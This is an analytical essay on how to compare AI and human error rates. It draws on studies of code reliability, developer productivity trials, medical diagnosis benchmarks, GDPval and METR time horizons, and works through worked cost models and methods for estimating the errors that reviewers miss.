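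Bugs in ordinary software show a similar pattern. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) examined 16 open-source projects, where developers fixed many bugs on the day they appeared. The others most often lasted 128 to 256 days in Python projects and 256 to 512 days in Java projects. The true figures are higher, because the researchers could only date each bug from the oldest version in which they could reproduce it.

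### How many mistakes people make

People make far more programming errors than remain in their finished products. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles four collections of results from industry code inspections, about 10,000 inspections in all. Average error rates in the collections ranged from 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets alone made errors in 3.9% of cells. The reports on code date from 1986 to 2006, and modern editors flag some mistakes as people type, so current rates may be lower.

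People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko says a lone inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in code. An earlier paper, *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010), gives 40% to 60%. Software companies therefore inspect code in teams and in several rounds, and spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection. By Aurigemma and Panko's figures, this reduces the error rate from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.2% when the product ships. About 95% of the errors are gone by then, so comparing an AI's first draft with shipped software would be unfair to the AI.

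Spreadsheets get much less testing. Aurigemma and Panko suggest this is because a faulty program often crashes, while a faulty spreadsheet just shows a wrong number. Error rates in spreadsheets that companies actually use are almost as high as in newly built ones, and intensive inspections found errors in 94% of 85 such spreadsheets. Even if each cell has only a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance of including at least one error.

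Yet people who build spreadsheets are very confident in them. Panko attributes this to people being unaware of most of their errors. They remember the ones they fixed but don't know how many remain. If Panko is right, people would underestimate human error rates even if they had never used AI.

### AI-written and human-written code

Several studies compare code written by AI and by people, but they count different things. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran automatic checks on more than 500,000 code samples. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked at whether developers at one company had to fix bugs soon after submitting AI-written code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts, which undo changes already accepted into a project. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*,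 counted reverts, failed builds and reviewers' objections at Google.

Two other studies measured how soon someone modified each line of code: *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) and *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026).

| Study | Observation window | What it counted | Result for AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* | None | Flaws visible to automatic checks | More high-risk security flaws, fewer maintainability problems |
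| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | 7 and 14 days | Bug fixes by the same developer | No clear difference after allowing for how busy the developer was |
| Kraishan | 90 days | Reverts | 6.1% to 14.5% depending on the agent, against 11.5% for humans |
| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | Modified lines | Modified later if a person supervised the agent; no reliable difference for an autonomous agent |
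| *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* | Up to 12 months | Modified lines | Similar rate overall, but a 49% higher rate of corrections |
| Tran and colleagues | 12-month study period | Reverts | About 0.9 times the human rate |

Most of these windows are short compared with how long bugs last. If bugs surfaced at a steady rate and half of them took longer than 0.7 years, as in the Linux kernel, only about 22% would surface within 90 days and 4% within 14 days. Real projects fix more bugs on the first day than this assumes, but more of their bugs also last for years.

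A short window biases the comparison only if one side's bugs take longer to surface. Xia and Miller checked for this by comparing the first 21 days with the period afterwards, and found no clear change in how AI code fared relative to human code.

### More early errors, fewer reverts

The Google study is the most informative about timing because it covers both early and late errors. AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones and drew 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting. Someone who judged by these early errors would think that AI was clearly worse than people, but developers later reverted the AI-generated changes slightly less often.

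Part of the early difference arises because the AI changes were longer. The median AI change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change, and Tran and colleagues did not adjust these ratios for length. The AI code may have drawn fewer objections per line than the human code.

Reverts don't capture every late problem either. Over the year, the share of computing power used by mostly AI-written functions grew by about 31% and their share of memory by 36%, compared with 25% on both measures for mostly human-written functions. Developers rarely revert a change for being slightly wasteful, so this kind of inefficiency can build up without making anyone think worse of AI.

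*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after AI-written code than after other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that the extra fixes came from more activity overall rather than from more bugs. A manager who noticed only the fixes would blame the AI for errors it may not have made.

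### Which agent, and which measure?

Revert rates can differ more between two AI agents than between AI and people. Kraishan found that developers reverted 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent designed to work on its own. The rate for all five agents combined works out at 7.7%, well below the human rate of 11.5%. Without Codex, which made about three-quarters of the AI changes, the AI rate is 13.0%. People who have used different agents could therefore disagree about AI without being biased.

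These rates are probably too high for both AI and humans. Kraishan counted any commit (a saved set of changes) that looked like a revert and touched the file that the original change had edited most, so some of those commits may have undone other work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, put the revert rate for individual commits by Anthropic's agent Claude Code at 1.1%, which was 32% lower than the rate for human commits. Kraishan's rate for larger changes by the same agent was 10.5%.

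The census also found that AI had made the last commit before a human bug fix less often than its share of commits would predict. This measure has no fixed observation window. It is also weak evidence of who caused the bug, because developers may have edited the same file many times while the bug went unnoticed.

Rahman and colleagues showed how much method can matter. They compared 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Almost none of these comparisons suggested that people modified code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested this when the researchers treated every line as independent. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did, no more than expected by chance.

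The result can even depend on the unit of counting. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, AI code lasted longer than human code in the same projects when each submission counted equally, but not when each line counted equally.

A modified line also doesn't necessarily contain an error, since people change working code to add features. Xia and Miller found more corrections, which addresses this problem, but Rahman and colleagues found in their own data that the result depended on how researchers classified the reason for each change.

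Developers who spend an afternoon fixing an agent's bug will probably remember it better than those whose agent fixed it overnight. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked fixes within 30 days and, according to Rahman and colleagues, found that most fixes to agents' code came from the agent that wrote it. In Rahman and colleagues' own data, however, people made most of the changes to agents' code.

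Another problem with all of these studies of real projects is that people chose which tasks to give the agents. If they chose easier ones, the agents' code will look better than it should. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI writes more reliable code than people. But it gives little support to the idea that AI code generally breaks more often than human code after passing review, even though AI makes more errors that are visible before then.

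### Developers who thought they were faster

People who see AI fail don't always form a low opinion of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 to test whether AI tools saved experienced programmers time. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

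The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time per task by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast larger time savings than the developers did.

The developers had seen many AI errors. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They still overestimated how much it had helped. They could see when a suggestion was wrong but not how long the same task would have taken without AI.

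The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR started another experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both results could be due to chance. METR also considers them unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

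People's own estimates remain much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues found a similar mistake on much simpler tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. Their three studies had 2,691 participants. One group predicted that a chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but the people who did the tasks saved only 7.5 seconds on average, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone.

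Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. People who had first done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, while those who had started without it chose it for 27.7%. The group that started with AI was also more likely to believe that AI was faster.

These studies measured beliefs about time, not errors, and a developer can overestimate the time AI saves while knowing exactly how often its code fails. The studies do show that people can form too favorable an impression of AI while watching it work, even when its mistakes are easy to see.

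### Comparing costs instead of visible errors

A company deciding who should do a job needs to know how many errors to expect and what each one costs. Suppose a human does a task for $400 and makes an error 4% of the time, and reviewers catch half of these errors. An AI does the same task for $80, including review, and makes an error 10% of the time, and reviewers catch four-fifths of them. An error that reviewers catch costs $50 to fix, while one they miss costs $5,000.

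expected cost = cost of the work + caught error rate × $50 + escaped error rate × $5,000

human: $400 + 2% × $50 + 2% × $5,000 = $501

AI: $80 + 8% × $50 + 2% × $5,000 = $184

Reviewers see four times as many errors from the AI as from human workers, but the extra errors add only $3 to the cost of a task. The errors reviewers miss are the expensive ones, and these occur in 2% of tasks for both.

The AI's advantage depends on reviewers continuing to catch its errors, which automation bias could prevent. Each error that escapes instead of being caught costs an extra $4,950. The AI starts with an advantage of $317, so it can afford this many more escaped errors:

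$317 ÷ $4,950 = 6.4% of tasks

The AI and the human therefore cost the same when errors escape review on 8.4% of the AI's tasks. The AI makes errors on 10% of tasks, so the human is cheaper only if reviewers miss more than 84% of those errors.

The margin is much smaller if an escaped error costs $50,000:

| AI errors that escape, as a share of tasks | Share of AI errors caught | AI cost if an escaped error costs $5,000 | AI cost if it costs $50,000 |
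|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | $184 | $1,084 |
| 3% | 70% | $234 | $1,584 |
| 5% | 50% | $333 | $2,583 |
| 10% | 0% | $580 | $5,080 |
| *Human, for comparison* | *50%* | *$501* | *$1,401* |

If an escaped error costs $50,000, the break-even rate falls to about 2.6%. If reviewers caught 70% of the AI's errors instead of 80%, the human would be the better choice for the company. As the cost of an escaped error rises, the break-even rate approaches the human's own 2% and the AI's lower price matters less.

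The company can misjudge how many errors have escaped if it guesses from the errors it sees. For human work, one error escapes for every one that reviewers catch. A manager who saw AI errors on 8% of tasks and assumed the same ratio would conclude that errors had escaped on another 8%. At $5,000 per escaped error, the manager would put the AI's cost at $484 and still narrowly choose it. At $50,000, the manager would estimate $4,084 instead of the true $1,084 and wrongly choose the human.

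The opposite mistake is also possible. If reviewers caught only a tenth of the AI's errors, they would see errors on 1% of its tasks, half the rate they see for the human. The AI would look more reliable than the human, even though another 9% of its tasks contained undetected errors.

Waiting for escaped errors to surface could take years. A faster way to estimate them is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 16 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That range is narrow enough to show that the AI is cheaper when an escaped error costs $5,000, because reviewers then need to catch at least 16% of errors. At $50,000 they need to catch about 74%, which falls inside the range, so 20 planted errors are too few to tell whether the AI is cheaper. Aurigemma and Panko warn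 that people tend to plant simpler errors than those that occur naturally, so the test may overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

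## Tests that compare AI with human workers

In a formal test, researchers choose the tasks and usually know the right answers, so they can count AI and human errors on the same day. That removes the feedback delay that distorts workplace comparisons. But a test can still favor one side by giving it more time, better tools, more attempts or a more lenient grader.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described the system as "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians on complex cases.

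The study used 304 of these cases, all from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the AI got 83% of them right. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the AI got 80% right and physicians got 47%.

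The gap looks larger if we count errors instead of correct answers. On the complex cases, the AI was 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with references, but the physicians made 3.8 times as many errors (64% vs. 17%). On the emergency cases, the AI was 1.7 times as accurate, and the physicians made 2.7 times as many errors.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test in detail. The AI or physician started with a summary of two or three sentences, then could ask questions and order tests before committing to one final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acted as a gatekeeper, revealing each finding only when asked for it.

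When someone ordered a test that was not in the published case, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. In pilot studies, it had answered "Not Available" instead, which hinted that the person was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

### Were the physicians at a disadvantage?

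The AI and the physicians started with the same information and used the same gatekeeper. The 21 physicians in the 2025 version had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, because the cases are online and a search could have found the answer. They also could not use other online medical information or AI tools.

That rule mattered because physicians normally look things up. In the *Science* results, physicians with references had an error rate 14 percentage points lower than those without, but they still made far more errors than the AI.

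The AI could have had another advantage if it had seen the published cases during training. Nori and colleagues therefore set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The physicians attempted only these 56, while the main AI results covered all 304 cases. The AI did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones, tending to do slightly better, so this difference did not help it.

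The choice of physicians is a bigger problem. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years of experience. In practice, they would refer many such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with teams of generalists and specialists. The study supports using the AI where the alternative is a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show whether a hospital should replace a team with it.

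The AI also had more chances to get each case right, because its most accurate setup simulated several panels of doctors and combined their conclusions, while each physician worked alone. This raised accuracy only modestly. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3, the model used to simulate the panels, reached 78.6% by itself, a single panel reached 81.9%, and the combined panels reached 85.5%.

### What counted as a mistake

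Another copy of o3 graded the diagnoses on a five-point scale written by physicians. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Naming the right type of disease but the wrong cause counted as an error. The same scale applied to the AI and the physicians.

A model might give higher grades to answers that resemble its own, so physicians at Microsoft also graded 56 diagnoses by the AI and 56 by humans. They disagreed with o3 about whether a diagnosis was correct in only five of the 112 cases, and in four of those they thought o3's grade was too strict. Grading errors that rare could not explain a gap of about 60 points.

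A more serious limitation is that every patient in the complex cases was ill, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Suppose 2,000 people see a doctor and 100 have a disease as hard to diagnose as those in the study. At the error rates in *Science*, the AI would misdiagnose 17 of the 100, and physicians with references would misdiagnose 64. If the AI also diagnosed a disease in 5% of the 1,900 healthy people, and physicians did so in 1%, the AI would make 112 errors in total and the physicians 83. The 5% and 1% are invented to show how the ranking could reverse.

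Chance is a smaller concern for the AI's result. With 304 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 83% runs from about 79% to 87%. The uncertainty about physicians is harder to calculate because the 764 diagnoses in the 2025 version came from 21 physicians, some much better than others, so the results are not independent. The best physician got 41% right, about twice the average.

Some human baselines include too few people to be useful. *AgentClinic*, a similar test with simulated patients, put physicians' accuracy at 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, based on three physicians. That range, from 25.5% to 82.5%, includes the scores of eight of the 11 AI models tested, so we can't conclude much about whether those eight were better or worse than physicians.

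### When graders don't know who did the work

Reviewers may judge work differently when they know it came from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, for example, education experts reviewed scores that were too harsh, and they left identical scores 22% further from the fair mark when the scores were labelled as AI's rather than a human's. At that rate, if they left a human's score 5 points too low, they would leave the AI's 6.1 points too low. A researcher who relied on such reviewers would underestimate how harsh the AI's scores were.

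Labels don't always have this effect. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, managers on average found errors about equally well whether the work was labeled as coming from an AI tool or a human. Researchers can't know in advance in which direction a label will bias their graders, so removing it is safer.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026), a Harvard study, compared OpenAI's o1-preview with doctors. According to Fortune (2026), two attending physicians (senior hospital doctors) and the AI each diagnosed the same patients. Two other attending physicians then assessed the diagnoses without knowing which were the AI's.

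epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the study included 76 emergency department cases. The AI's lead was largest at triage, when staff first assess a patient and have the least information. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases at that stage, compared with 55.3% for one physician and 50.0% for the other.

Those percentages correspond to 51 correct cases out of 76 for the AI, and 42 and 38 for the physicians. If we treat the results as independent, the AI's nine-case lead could easily be due to chance, but its 13-case lead probably isn't. Because everyone diagnosed the same patients, comparing the results case by case would be more precise.

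Blind grading removes the effect of the label, but graders may still recognize AI work by its style. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 94% of people with an AI adviser guessed that it was an AI. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess who produced each piece of work. If most guess correctly, the grading wasn't really blind.

Blinding also can't help graders find errors they don't know how to recognize. In the diagnostic studies, the AI and the physicians worked from text, so nobody tested whether either would miss a rash or a patient's trouble breathing. If the reference diagnosis is wrong, graders will count a correct answer as an error.

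### Comparing finished work

Many products of office work, unlike diagnoses, have no reference answer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) therefore relies on experts' comparisons. The test covers 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation judge whether the AI's or a human's finished work is better, without knowing which is which.

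In the first results, from September 2025, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. That model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A score of 83% means that experts preferred the human's version 17% of the time, not that the AI made errors in 17% of tasks. The AI's work could lose because it was badly laid out, or win despite a serious mistake because the human had made a worse one. If both overlooked the same tax rule, the expert might call it a tie.

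Counting ties as successes can also make both sides look good. Suppose the AI wins 35% of comparisons, the human wins 40% and the other 25% are ties. The AI is then "as good as or better than" the human in 60% of comparisons, and the human is as good as or better than the AI in 65%.

When an expert compares AI work with human work by reading both, the test misses mistakes that would only show up later. If the AI is better at avoiding visible mistakes than hidden ones, the comparison will overstate the quality of its work.

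### What a 50% success rate leaves out

METR's time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers first record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how an AI's chance of success depends on that time. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the AI's chance of success reaches a chosen level, usually 50%.

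A time horizon of ten hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, not that the AI works for ten hours.

METR has had to find harder tasks as models improve. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR notes that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. For its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR used new tasks with checkable answers. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

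Few employers would accept a 50% error rate, so METR also calculates 80% time horizons. In February 2026, its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β]

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two published figures imply that β is about 0.53. We can then work out the task length at other success rates:

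| Chance of success | Human task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 90% | about 14 minutes |
| 95% | about 3 minutes |
| 99% | about 9 seconds |

The last three rows follow from the shape of the curve, and METR did not measure them directly. The 99% figure is especially doubtful, since one faulty test question could change it greatly. But the table shows why two people can disagree about the same model without either misjudging it. Someone who accepts a 20% error rate could give it hour-long tasks, while someone who accepts only 5% would have to keep to tasks of a few minutes.

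A time horizon also doesn't compare AI and human error rates. In its original 2025 method, METR averaged only the times of people who succeeded at a task. Suppose half of the people who try a task finish it in four hours and the other half give up after eight. The recorded human time would be four hours. If a company kept assigning the task to new people until one succeeded, it would on average have one failed attempt for each success and pay for 12 hours. An AI with a 50% success rate on this task would be as reliable as the people, but that rate would look poor beside a human time that includes only successes.

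Automatic scoring can miss errors too, as METR found when it checked AI-written code by hand.

### More time can reverse the ranking

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, and it shows how much the result can depend on the time limit. The test is now mainly of historical interest. According to METR's November 2026 report, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks.

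When both sides had two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents progressed quickly at first and then improved little, while the experts took longer to get started but kept improving.

Someone who compared the AI with the human workers after two hours would have thought much better of the AI than someone who waited until the end of the day. The early evidence favored the AI, contrary to the usual suspicion that early evidence makes AI look worse than it is.

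Neither side had to spend all of its time on one attempt. The 32 hours combined several attempts, and only the best score counted. This helps whoever can make many quick attempts with varied results. If an AI succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

In RE-Bench, a computer scored every attempt, so finding the best one was easy, but at work someone has to recognize it. A reviewer who can't tell good attempts from bad ones and picks at random still has only a 50% chance of getting a good one. Repeated attempts also help less when an AI keeps making the same mistake.

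### Designing a fairer comparison

Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025, after finding that many baselines were too poorly designed or described to support claims that AI had outperformed people. They used it to review 115 existing baselines. The checklist covers how researchers design the comparison, recruit people, run the test, analyze the results and report what they did.

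Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether an AI or its claims staff make more errors. It could follow the checklist's general approach and add some steps to deal with hidden errors:

- Assign 1,000 real claims to the AI and 1,000 to the staff at random, so that neither gets the easier ones. Give both the same documents and let the staff use the references they normally use.
- Decide beforehand what counts as an error and how serious each type is. Allow each side the number of attempts it would get in practice.
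- Put all decisions in the same format, mix them together and have reviewers check them without knowing who made them.
- Plant known errors in extra decisions from each side to find out what share the reviewers catch.
- Follow every claim for 12 months after the decision, and count errors that come to light through appeals or complaints.
- Release the results only after the last claim has completed its 12 months.

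Giving each claim its own 12 months keeps the count from favoring whichever side made more of its decisions recently.

If the company released early results, managers might stop using the AI, or check it more closely, before anyone had found most of the staff's errors, and that would affect the rest of the test. The company should still tell managers about dangerous errors immediately, which it can do without publishing a running score.

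The test also needs enough tasks. If one side errs on 5% of tasks and the other on 10%, researchers need about 430 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After 100 tasks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, using a one-sided 95% limit. After 2,000 error-free tasks, the limit would be 0.15%. Because an AI completes more tasks in the same time, researchers can show that it is reliable much sooner than they can for a person.

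### Correcting for missed errors

Suppose the insurer plants 100 errors in the AI's work and 100 in the staff's, and its reviewers catch 80 of the errors planted in the AI's work but only 40 of those planted in the staff's. They also find 60 other errors in the AI's 1,000 claims and 30 in the staff's, so the AI appears to make twice as many errors. The reviewers didn't know who had handled each claim, so labels can't explain the difference in catch rates. Perhaps the AI's typical errors contradict the documents in the file, while the staff's often involve a phone call that nobody wrote down.

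To estimate the true error rate, we divide the known error rate by the detection rate:

AI: 6% ÷ 0.8 = 7.5%

staff: 3% ÷ 0.4 = 7.5%

By this estimate, the AI and the staff are equally accurate. The correction is the same as the one for crashes that drivers never report, except that the company itself measures the share of missing errors.

Both estimates are uncertain, because the reviewers might have caught more or fewer errors by chance:

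| | AI | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 1,000 claims | 60 | 30 |
| Known error rate | 6% | 3% |
| Planted errors caught | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Estimated true error rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 5.8% to 9.8% | 4.9% to 11.5% |

The staff's true error rate could be anywhere from about 40% below the AI's to 65% above it. The known errors alone imply that the AI makes between 1.3 and 3.1 times as many errors as the staff. Because that range excludes equal error rates, the company would have been confident, without the correction, in the false conclusion that the AI makes more errors.

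The correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, but Aurigemma and Panko warn that people tend to plant simpler errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted AI errors but only 60% of the real ones, the correction gives an AI error rate of 7.5% when the true rate is 10%. The company can reduce this problem by planting copies of real mistakes from earlier work by the AI and the human workers. It should also remove false alarms before making the correction, because dividing by the detection rate would inflate them too.

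Having two reviewers check the same work independently provides another estimate, without any planted errors. Suppose the first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 20 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's errors, so we can guess that they caught half of all errors. That gives a total of 60:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so they probably missed about ten. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. If neither reviewer can recognize a certain type of error, the formula leaves it out completely. Two AI reviewers trained on similar data may share many such gaps, so at least one reviewer should work in a different way.

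The insurer can check both methods against the errors that surface during the 12-month window. If its correction is right, reviewers missed about 15 of the AI's errors and 45 of the staff's, so appeals and complaints should reveal no more than roughly those numbers. If 40 new AI errors surface, the AI's known error rate will already be 10%, above the upper end of its confidence interval, and the planted errors were probably too easy to catch. If few surface, the estimate could still be wrong, because customers may never discover that their claims were decided wrongly.
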